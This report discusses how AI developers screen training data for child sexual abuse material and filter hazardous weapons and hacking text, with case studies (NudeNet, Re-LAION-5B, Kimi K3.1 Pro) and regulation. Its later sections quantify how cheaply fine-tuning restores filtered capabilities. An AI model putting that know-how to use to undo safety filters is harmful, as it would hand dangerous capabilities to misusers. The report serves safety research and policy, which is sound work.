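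## Checking a claim that a dataset was screened

Most people who use a training dataset did not build it, so they have to rely on the builder's claim that it was screened, which is often only a sentence long. In *Safety by Design*, a progress report for Thorn, Portnoff and Simpson (2025) record only that OpenAI takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content from its training data and processes less personal data. Those steps could mean comparing every file with several hash lists, or running an adult-content filter that nobody has tested on CSAM.

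### What a good statement contains

Here is an invented statement for a dataset of stored image files:

> On 2 March 2026 we compared all 400 million files with the IWF Hash List and NCMEC's list for companies, both downloaded that day. We used MD5 on every file and PhotoDNA on the 396 million that opened as pictures. We removed all 6,000 matching files. A hotline reviewed them and confirmed 150 as CSAM, which we reported to NCMEC with their web addresses. We repeat the scan every six months and publish each result here. We ask anyone who suspects that an image is illegal to send our safety team its row number, not the image.

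A reader can work out that one match in 40 was CSAM, and that the dataset had contained at least one known abuse image per 2.7 million files. A reader can also see the weak points: the scan checked four million files only for exact matches, and it could not find images that analysts listed after 2 March.

| What to look for | What a vague answer can hide |
|---|---|
| Names of the lists | A short list, or a filter that uses no list of known CSAM |
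| Date of each list | Images that analysts listed later |
| Kind of hash | Exact matching only, which misses resized copies |
| Share of files scanned | Dead links, damaged files or whole sources that the builder skipped |
| Number of matches | A scan that failed without an error message |
| Results of review | Matches that nobody checked, most of which may be false |
| What happened to the matches | Images that the builder deleted but never reported, and that are still online |
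| Dates of repeat scans | A single scan several years ago |
| A contact for reports | Warnings that reach nobody |

The number of matches means little without the number that reviewers confirmed. Amazon (2026) published both, and there were 250 times as many matches as confirmed cases. A dataset builder who reports no matches should say how they tested the screening software.

The builder should keep thresholds, blocked words and the addresses of matches out of the public statement, because they could help people find abuse images or get them past a filter. A hotline or an auditor can check these details in private.

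Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) includes a precedent for a standard form, the child-safety model card, which is an information sheet that a developer publishes with a model. Kale and colleagues think such cards can help because filling one in makes a developer stop and consider the safeguards. But they point out that a developer can admit to having no safeguards and release the model anyway, and that offenders could use the cards to find unprotected models.

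### Re-LAION-5B and Google

Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version of LAION-5B, is an open dataset. Google publishes the weights of some models, such as Gemma, but not the data it trained them on. The table compares LAION's account of its clean-up with the one Google gave Thorn:

| | Re-LAION-5B | Google's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | IWF, C3P and Stanford, with the number of hashes from each | Not named |
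| Date | 2024, with a dated log | Some matches in 2025, no dates for the lists |
| Kind of hash | Exact | "Hash-matching", kind not given |
| Share scanned | Every image with a stored hash | Not given |
| Matches | 2,236 links, with a count for each list | "A number of instances" in 2025 |
| Review | LAION opened none of the links | Not given |
| Action | Removed, along with millions of other links | Removed, and the 2025 finds reported to NCMEC |
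| Repeat scans | None described, but others can repeat the check | Filtering at several stages of preparation |
| Contact | LAION acted on links from Human Rights Watch | Not given |

LAION answers far more of the questions, but that doesn't make its dataset cleaner. Google combines hash matching with child-safety classifiers, which can find images that nobody has listed. If Google applies both to every file, its screening is probably better than LAION's, but readers can't tell from its statement whether it does. Google could name its lists and publish the number of matches without revealing anything valuable about its training data.

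Google also told Thorn that many of its datasets come from sources with their own protections, such as Google Search, which removed more than a million web addresses from its index for CSAM in 2024. That figure covers the search index, not the training data. Those addresses were in the index until Google removed them, and removing them in 2024 did not take any material out of datasets that Google had already collected.

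### What eleven companies promised

Google made its statement under a voluntary agreement that Thorn and All Tech Is Human launched in April 2024. The other companies in the agreement are Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. All the companies promise to avoid or mitigate data with a known risk of containing CSAM, to detect and remove CSAM from their training data, and to report any CSAM they confirm. They also promise to address the risk of training image, video and audio generators on depictions of children alongside adult sexual content.

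The first annual report covers April 2024 to April 2025. Thorn published what the companies told it or linked to their own reports, and audited none of it. The answers still differ enough to be worth reading closely.

Meta calls its filtering comprehensive. It says it filters all the data it uses in research, including the data for its Llama models, except datasets that people have fully reviewed and data from platforms that it believes already screen for CSAM. It judges platforms partly by whether they ban such material and publicly claim to use standard tools against it. The exception for platforms is a serious gap, since some of the known abuse images in LAION-5B came from mainstream social media. A platform's public claim about its current moderation is also weak evidence of what was on it five years ago.

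Mistral AI reports that it has checked 100% of its datasets for CSAM, but according to a footnote, this figure refers to its filter for adult content. Mistral uses its own classifiers to remove all nudity and blocks domains associated with illegal material. Its entry doesn't mention a hash list. Removing all nudity is cautious, but Portnoff and Simpson warn that CSAM has features that may not appear in other nude images, such as poor production quality and attempts to hide where the picture was taken. Some exploitative images of children also show no nudity. The argument is sound, although Thorn benefits from it because it sells specialised detection tools.

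Metaphysic also reports 100% and says it found no CSAM. Its claim is more convincing because the company makes video for film studios, gets its data directly from them, and has people look at every item. A developer that trains on billions of web images cannot use the same approach.

Anthropic was the most open about what it had not finished. It said it was still setting up hash matching against standard lists and had begun using a general adult-content filter on crawled images. It did not train or release any models that produce images, video or audio in the period covered. These answers are more than a year old, and any of the companies may have improved its screening since.

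Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, lists the filtering of several companies' datasets as an achievement. It also says third-party assessments can find problems that a company's own staff miss. Nobody has yet published such an assessment of a signatory's training data.

### NudeNet

Outside checks have found abuse images in open datasets that people had used for years. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image-hosting services and adult pornography websites. Researchers used it to build software that detects nudity, often for content moderation. Academic Torrents, a website for sharing research data, had offered it since June 2019.

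In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) announced that it had used image matching and manual review to find nearly 680 images in NudeNet that it knew or suspected to be abusive. According to its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, more than 120 of the images showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors. Nearly 70 were explicit images of children who were or appeared to be prepubescent, and more than 130 were explicit images of older children.

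The total of 680 includes suspected images and other "harmful and abusive" pictures of minors, some of which may be legal, so it is not a count of confirmed CSAM. The three groups that C3P describes cover only about half of the total, even if none of them overlap. The total is also incomplete, because C3P did not search for abuse images that were new to it. A classifier might have found more, as one did in LAION-5B.

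C3P counted about one image in every 1,000 in NudeNet, compared with one validated instance for every 5.8 million links in LAION-5B. The two searches counted different things, and Stanford closely examined only a small part of LAION-5B, but those differences are unlikely to explain a more than 5,000-fold gap. NudeNet's makers set out to collect nude images, partly from adult websites, so they were far more likely to pick up sexual images of children than someone collecting captioned pictures of all kinds. Anyone who builds a dataset of sexual images, even for a good purpose, should therefore expect to find CSAM and arrange screening in advance.

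C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It looked at 50 of these and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. C3P did not describe the 50 as a random sample, so multiplying these numbers by five would be only a guess at the totals. (At least one copy of a later news story gives the 13 as 134, which is impossible in a sample of 50.)

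The 13 teams probably had abuse images on their computers. People who download a torrent usually also send pieces of it to other users as they download, so some researchers may have distributed the images without knowing it. The teams that used only the classifier never had to store the images, but the classifier had been trained on them.

C3P sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and the images are no longer available there. Their removal did not delete the copies people had downloaded over six years. Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of technology, called the presence of known abuse images in such datasets "largely preventable". He is right at least about the known victims, because somebody with access to C3P's hashes could have searched 700,000 files in a day.

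404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* brought the news to a wider audience, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1349* gives the date as 24 October 2025. C3P began investigating after a tip, but neither account identifies the sender.

### The developer who lost his account

The tip came from Mark Russo, an independent developer, who contacted 404 Media after reading its story. He was making an app that detects sexual images on a user's device, and had downloaded NudeNet to test the app. He unzipped the files into his Google Drive, and soon afterwards, on 31 July 2025, Google suspended his account for content involving child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how he remained locked out for months, although he had reported the dataset to the right organisations.

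Russo lost 14 years of email and the Google services he used to run his apps and earn money from them. He appealed the same day, explaining that the images came from a research dataset he had believed contained only adults. Google rejected that appeal and a second one. He also contacted NCMEC and C3P. Google restored the account only after 404 Media asked about it, and acknowledged that its review "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious".

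Google's software was right that at least some of the files were CSAM. Academics had used the dataset for six years without anyone getting it taken down. Google's reviewers then mistakenly treated Russo, who had the dataset for research, as a suspected offender. He could not have checked the files beforehand, because the organisations that keep hash lists do not normally give them to individuals.

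After his experience, a developer who finds an abuse image in a dataset may reasonably fear losing an account or facing the police, and may decide it is safer to delete the files without telling anyone. If he had done that, NudeNet would have stayed online. Cloud companies could reduce this risk by checking whether a match belongs to a public dataset and, if so, alerting a hotline and the dataset's host. C3P recommends that distributors of datasets and AI models give users a way to report illegal content. It also wants university ethics boards to ask where a project's data comes from and what the researchers have done to make sure it contains no abuse images.

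### Why outsiders can audit open datasets

Stanford's search of LAION-5B also began with an outsider's tip. In both cases, investigators could get the dataset, compare it with hash lists and tell the host exactly what they had found. Openness can also reveal how a project made its decisions. For example, 404 Media could read the public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the risk of illegal images.

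An outsider cannot run any of these checks on a closed dataset and can only examine the model, which is a poor substitute. Researchers can sometimes extract training images from a model, but Kale and colleagues explain that current methods would require prompting it for abuse images, which is illegal in the United States. A refusal would prove little, since a company can train a model to refuse such requests regardless of what its training data contained. If the model did produce such an image, it might have combined things it had learned separately.

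The public record of failures is biased. LAION-5B and NudeNet have bad reputations partly because anyone could inspect them. A company that never scans, publishes or reports on its data will have no recorded failures. Amazon's confirmed matches show that unpublished data can also contain known CSAM, as expected when companies crawl the same web.

Readers can fairly compare open datasets that an outside body has scanned with the same lists and the same kind of hash. They can also fairly compare what two developers disclose, which shows how far a reader can check the developers' claims but not how clean their data is. Ranking open and closed datasets by the number of abuse images found in them mostly reflects how thoroughly people have searched each one.

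Closed developers could allow an audit without publishing their data. An auditor could compute hashes on the company's own machines and let a hotline compare them with its lists, so neither the company nor the auditor would have to open an image. Kale and colleagues call for research on auditing without images. It is difficult to confirm that the hashes cover the whole dataset, because a company could hand over hashes for only the cleanest part. The auditor would need to check the number of files against the company's training records and confirm that the hashes of some randomly chosen files were in the set. Kale and colleagues suspect that many companies have little incentive to grant such access.

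### The 12,000 reports from other companies

In 2025, companies other than Amazon sent NCMEC more than 12,000 reports of CSAM found in their AI training data, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*.

In January 2026 the number had seemed much smaller. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had together made "a handful of reports", though these gave more detail about where the material came from (MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material* repeats the remark). The official may have meant a handful compared with a million, or NCMEC may have found more of these reports when it sorted the year's total. NCMEC has not explained the difference.

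The count does not show how many abuse images there were. One report can contain several files, and two companies that crawl the same website can report the same picture. NCMEC relies on companies to state that a file came from training data, so some of the AI-related reports it could not classify may belong in the count too.

NCMEC also does not publish how many of the 12,000 reports a person had reviewed. If every report contained one confirmed image, the other companies found almost three times as many confirmed images as Amazon's 4,376. If they were right as rarely as Amazon was at first, they found about 50. NCMEC's published information does not rule out either extreme, although the extra detail in the reports suggests these companies took more care.

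Even an accurate count of images would not show whose data was cleanest, because a company that doesn't scan reports none. Comparing companies also requires knowing how many files each one scanned and which lists it used. Suppose one company finds 3,000 abuse images in ten billion files and another finds 300 in 100 million. The first company reports ten times as many images, but its data contains a tenth as many known images per file.

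NCMEC could make the number much more useful by publishing it for each company, with confirmed and unreviewed reports in separate columns. The companies would have to supply how many files they scanned. Some might scan less to avoid attention, so it would help if regulators and journalists treated a company that reports nothing with as much suspicion as one that reports a lot.

### Which rules reach training datasets

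None of the main rules and promises legally obliges a dataset builder to compare files with a hash list:

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Does it reach training datasets? |
|---|---|---|
| Thorn and All Tech Is Human principles | Voluntary, eleven companies in the first annual report | Yes, for those companies |
| Protocol from Thorn and the UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary, published December 2025 | Partly, as advice to developers |
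| EU AI Act, summary of training data | Binding, with a later deadline for older models | Yes, but it requires disclosure, not a scan |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Yes, through documentation |
| US PROACTIV bill | Not law | It would, as voluntary guidance |
| UK law on authorised testing | Passed in April 2026, needs government authorisation | No, it covers testing models |
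| Ofcom's hash-matching rules | Binding on the online services they cover | Only indirectly |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the kind of statement described above. Companies that provide general-purpose models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for this summary includes a general description of how the company avoided or removed illegal content. The requirement covers models released since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could start fining companies in August 2026.

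A company could probably complete that part of the template by writing that it used hash matching and classifiers, which would answer hardly any of the questions in the checklist. Also, because the duty is tied to the model, a group that publishes only a dataset doesn't have to file a summary. Neither does a group that trains a narrow tool such as a nudity detector, so the summary would not have exposed the problem in NudeNet.

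Thorn, which contributed to the EU's code of practice, says the code requires companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data and to treat CSAM as a systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies prepare the documentation mainly for regulators, so the public may never see it.

In July 2025, U.S. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology one year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in training data. It covers datasets built with crawlers or scrapers, and applies to AI developers and to people who specialise in preparing training data.

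The bill's main incentive is legal protection. Courts would have to dismiss lawsuits over detecting, removing or reporting CSAM if the developer had followed the framework, except in cases such as gross negligence or intentional misconduct. This could reassure a company that fears being sued over a mistaken report. It would probably help a university group less, because the group's greatest fear is prosecution for possessing the files, and the bill refers to a "cause of action", which normally means a civil claim. BillTrack50's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) still showed the bill in committee in May 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

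*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) introduced a British "technology testing defence" for people who test AI models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the government will be able to authorise a small number of organisations to test whether a model can generate CSAM. Without the defence, they would risk committing a crime by making the images. The defence does not give permission to search datasets, and it does not cover someone who finds abuse images in a web crawl.

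The UK Parliament passed these measures in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Only some of the Act came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Act also creates an offence for AI models optimised to produce CSAM, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the section on such image generators as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. In any case, a developer who trained a general model on a badly screened dataset has not optimised it to produce CSAM.

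The protocol from Thorn and the UK AI Security Institute discusses training data but lists reliable detection of CSAM there as an unsolved technical problem. Thorn (2025) presents the protocol as part of an effort to let outsiders measure and audit safeguards. Thorn is also leading work on an international standard through the engineering body IEEE, whose working group voted in September 2025 to put a draft to ballot. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the British government was asked in January whether it would make the protocol's recommendations mandatory. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied by pointing to the existing ban on CSAM, the duties of online services and the bill then before Parliament.

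Ofcom's rules require hash matching only from online services. They now cover more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. This should help future datasets, because a crawler will find fewer known abuse images on sites that check their files. It doesn't help with crawls made before the rules, or with sites that ignore them.

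## Which parts carry over to other hazardous content

Some developers also try to keep terrorist propaganda, non-consensual intimate images, and text about weapons or hacking out of their training data. Hash lists work for CSAM because four conditions hold:

- The same files keep recurring.
- Nearly every country bans the material, at least when it shows young children.
- An authorised body checks each file before listing it.
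- The harm lies in the file itself, whatever a model learns from it.

Terrorist videos and adult intimate images meet some of these conditions. Text about weapons meets almost none of them.

### Terrorist material

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit with 39 member companies, runs a hash list for terrorist and violent extremist material. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the list held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. They represent 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts related to PDF documents), an average of about six hashes per item.

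Terrorist files clearly recur. The database has 90,772 hashes for the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the attacker live-streamed, and 119,764 for a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India. Most of these hashes are probably from edited or re-encoded copies, because the attackers produced little footage.

Companies agree much less about what counts as terrorist material than about what counts as child abuse material. At first, GIFCT accepted only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIL, which left out attackers with other ideologies. In 2019 it added footage that attackers had made of their own violence, and after a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda. It now uses its own criteria instead of following any one government's list. About 92% of the hashes are labelled with a type of behaviour,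 and about three-quarters of those are labelled as glorification of terrorist acts. It is much harder to decide whether a video glorifies an attack than whether a group is on a sanctions list. A news report or a human rights archive may use the same footage, and a hash match can't show why somebody published it.

No authorised body verifies the entries. A member company that finds a file decides whether it fits the criteria and adds the hash, and GIFCT can add hashes too. When another member finds a match, it makes its own decision about the file. Members can comment on each other's entries, but only about 2% of the hashes have any feedback. Most of that feedback agrees with the entry, but it is little evidence about the other 98%. Some companies have to delete the original file after a set period, and then they can no longer recheck their own entry. They may withdraw the hash for that reason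 alone, even if nobody has changed their mind about the file.

GIFCT has tried to improve this. Its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes a working group on the inclusion criteria. It also describes recommendations on transparency and accuracy from START, a terrorism research consortium. GIFCT planned to carry them out during 2025.

No developer appears to have published an account of screening a training dataset against the database. Google, Meta and Microsoft train AI models and have access to the database, but GIFCT says members use the hashes mainly on content that users upload. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025 but is not among the companies GIFCT lists as using the database. A small dataset project would struggle to join, because members must handle user reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and publicly commit to human rights.

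A builder who does get access should start with the hashes for specific attacks, about 13% of the total. These cover footage the perpetrators produced, so they are less open to dispute. Matches labelled as glorification need more care, especially if the dataset is meant to cover news or history.

### Intimate images of adults

StopNCII.org lets adults hash their own intimate images. UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Marks Major Milestone in the Fight Against Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse* explains that the person creates the hash on their own device and sends only the hash. Participating platforms compare it with users' uploads and check any match against their own policies. The service now protects two million images, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*.

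Copies of non-consensual intimate images spread much as CSAM does, so matching can find them. But whether sharing an image is abusive depends on consent, which isn't visible in the picture. The person depicted decides what goes on StopNCII's list, and nobody at StopNCII sees the image. Someone could therefore submit a lawful news photograph they dislike, and nobody would discover the mistake until a platform reviewed a match.

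A wrong entry matters less to a dataset builder than to a platform, as with CSAM lists, and the builder doesn't have to decide whether anyone consented. For similar reasons, LAION removed links to legal but private photographs of children. A builder could reasonably delete every match without review, as long as nobody treats a match as proof of a crime.

The bigger problem is coverage, because people can hash only images they know about and have a copy of. A scan with no matches would therefore be weak evidence that a dataset contains no such images. Access is another obstacle. StopNCII's aims for 2026 include signing up more platforms and sending them hashes automatically, and no dataset builder appears to have reported using its list.

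### Why file hashes fail for text

A sentence in a baking book might read, "Bake the loaf at 230°C for 35 minutes." A blog might put it as, "Give it a little over half an hour in a very hot oven, around 450 Fahrenheit." The sentences share hardly any words, but a reader learns the same thing from both. A hash of the book would not match the blog, and near-duplicate detection would catch a lightly edited copy of the book but not the blog's version.

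Technical knowledge that could help someone make a weapon appears in papers, textbooks, patents and forum posts, and a model may piece it together from several documents that are harmless on their own. Much of it is also legal and useful. A virology paper may help vaccine researchers far more often than it helps anyone dangerous. No hotline rules on which papers are acceptable.

Text is much easier to study than CSAM because researchers can usually read it. They can check what a filter flagged, train models with and without the flagged text, and ask those models questions. Filtering is meant to limit what a model can do, so researchers can judge a filter by testing the model instead of counting the files it removed.

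### Filtering text about weapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could keep them from learning biology related to weapons. As a proxy, they tested the models on closely related knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself, using a public set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP-Bio.

The project described in EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* used a two-stage filter. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the hazardous subject. A program then looked for those terms and immediately passed every document with few or none of them, which was more than 90% of the collection. A small classifier judged the remaining documents by their meaning. The blog post reports that the collection held more than 400 million documents and the list about 6,000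 terms. Because looking up words takes little computation, the filter used less than 1% as much as training the model.

The researchers also tried the word list without the classifier. In the last phase of training, which uses more specialised text, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the two together removed 4.96%. The classifier cleared almost half of the documents that the list flagged. This is a better use of a word list than in C4, which discarded every page its list flagged.

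The models had 6.9 billion parameters (weights). The usual form of the WMDP-Bio test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their unrelated abilities showed no decline.

But a filtered model can still use information it is given, and the filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Filtering therefore gives weak protection when a model can search the web, although a person could find the same page without the model. A technique called circuit breaking, which disrupts how a finished model processes a chosen subject, made the models worse at using such passages. No defence withstood further training combined with a supplied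 passage.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues reported a smaller effect at Anthropic (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on tests of general knowledge, science, prose and code did not drop significantly.

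Chen and colleagues also tried adding a list of names linked to these weapons, but it brought no consistent improvement, probably because the classifier had already caught most documents containing those names. The classifier that did best on their test documents made the filter slightly worse when added as a second step. An AI model had written the test documents, which may not have resembled real web pages. Anyone who builds a text filter should therefore test it on pages from the actual crawl.

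O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxic language. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. If they are right, removing terrorist propaganda from a text dataset would do little to stop a model from writing propaganda, because writing it requires no rare facts.

### Removing passages instead of documents

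Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove the model's knowledge of it while keeping its knowledge of biology. A filter that removes whole documents would discard a long biology article because of two medical sentences.

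They measured the effect by how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would take about one-thirtieth of the original amount when they removed documents, and less than one seven-thousandth when they removed tokens. The models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Both methods worked better as models grew, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger.

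Removing tokens also damaged knowledge of biology less for the same loss of medical knowledge. Some damage to neighbouring subjects is hard to avoid, so a filter's results should include a test of the nearest harmless subject as well as a general exam.

### How easily others can undo a filter

As with image generators, anyone who has a language model's weights can train it further, or fine-tune it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on text about the subject that had been filtered out. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Models whose developers had instead tried to suppress the knowledge after training withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

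Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

Maiwald's team studied models trained on protein sequences, which suit lists much better than ordinary text does because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. The team could remove every viral protein by its label and find close relatives to remove by comparing sequences, much as a perceptual hash finds altered copies of a picture. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their work on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap grew with model size. However, most of it came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost no effect on one of the main tests. A filter can therefore look effective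 on average and still fail on the items that matter most.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins brought the lost performance back. For the largest model, the computing cost was at most about $80.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make fine-tuning harder by using the removed documents during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Others then needed 20 times as much medical text to undo the result as they did after filtering alone:

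| Model | Removed subject | What it took to restore the ability |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | Resisted up to about 300 million tokens, less than $100 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, filtering only | Medicine | About 100,000 tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, same size, with the added steps | Medicine | About 2.1 million tokens |
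| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |

The results in these rows come from different tests, so they don't show that one filter is thousands of times stronger than another. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, while O'Brien's team asked models factual questions. Even the improved result of 2.1 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 novels.

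Another drawback of the added steps is that somebody has to keep the hazardous documents and train on them. A developer could lawfully do this with medical papers but not with CSAM.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weights model with about three trillion parameters. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that extended "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

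Moonshot tested the model on exploiting real software flaws, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also moved it from above DeepSeek's model to below it, which fits Moonshot's modest aim. But the released model still solves well over twice as many tasks as K3. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the uncut version's improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points).

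One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program, find a bug and test a fix has most of the skills it needs to exploit the bug, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. On a general coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The two results also differ in when the data was cut, so they don't fairly compare biology with hacking. O'Brien's team filtered its data before training began. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts could affect only the later training, and the model presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

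Outsiders can test a model like this without seeing its training data. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, gave Kimi K3 a different set of hacking tasks, and it scored 32%. But only Moonshot can measure the effect of the cuts, because it has not released the uncut version.

### The kinds of content compared

| Content | What identifies an item | Who can verify it | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a miss | What an outsider can check |
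|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | Hash of a known file | Hotlines and police | One harmless image, or a mistaken report | Another copy of a child's abuse, and legal risk for everyone who holds it | An open dataset, with an authorised partner |
| Terrorist images and videos | Hash of a known file, plus its context | The company that found it | Lost news footage or evidence | Propaganda or a victim's death stays in the data | Totals and labels, but not the entries |
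| Intimate images of adults | Hash from the person depicted | Mainly that person, who knows about consent | One lawful picture | Another copy of a private image | The size of the list, but not the entries |
| Text about weapons | Its meaning | Experts in the subject | Lost science, if there are many errors | Usually small for one document, but misses add up | The model's answers to harmless test questions |
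| Cyberattack material | The skill it teaches | Security experts | Weaker coding and defence | A model that helps attackers more | The model's score on hacking tests |

Each missed image matters because a real person is in it, whereas one missed text document usually matters little if the same facts are scarce in the rest of the data. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work well if it is set to remove more and the model is large enough. False positives are a greater concern with text because losing thousands of sound biology papers can weaken a model in a way that losing thousands of random photographs doesn't.

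A builder therefore needs separate rules for each kind of content. For CSAM, it makes sense to delete loose matches and report only confirmed ones. With hazardous text, there is usually nobody to report to, and the builder should spend reviewers' time on harmless documents that the filter removed.

### Should developers share a list of hazardous documents?

Developers could share their work on filtering text, as hotlines and GIFCT's members share hashes. Each company now builds its own filter. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering harmful text, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. A shared list would help small projects that can't afford biologists to review documents. It would also give auditors a common standard and let everyone benefit when a mistake is corrected.

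The main objection is that the list would show anyone who wanted to misuse it which documents to read. Because the computing needed for fine-tuning is cheap, O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be the main obstacle for someone trying to restore a model's dangerous knowledge. They point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, although their content is fairly harmless. A shared list of truly hazardous documents would give that person the material that is expensive to produce.

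Publishing hashes instead of titles would not stop people from using the list to find the documents. Most of the documents would be legal and still online, so someone with a copy of a web crawl could match the hashes against it and read them. Hotlines work to get CSAM taken down and possessing it is a crime, yet the list keepers still restrict access to their hashes.

A shared list would also be less useful than a CSAM list. It would miss every rewritten version of a document, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that a list of names adds little to a good classifier. The objection to sharing therefore seems stronger than the case for it, at least for a list that many companies could download.

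Developers can more safely share harmless test questions, filtering code and written definitions, which would let others repeat the work. A trained classifier needs more caution because someone could use it to find hazardous text in a crawl instead of removing it. EleutherAI could be fairly open about its data and results because the subject it tested was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but it still withheld the text it had filtered out.

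Hashes may still suit a few documents, such as a leaked technical manual that exists in only one version. A government body could keep those hashes to itself and compare them with hashes that dataset builders send in, as hotlines can already do for CSAM. The body should return its matches privately, with harmless documents mixed in, so that the builder's deletion list doesn't become a guide to the hazardous ones.
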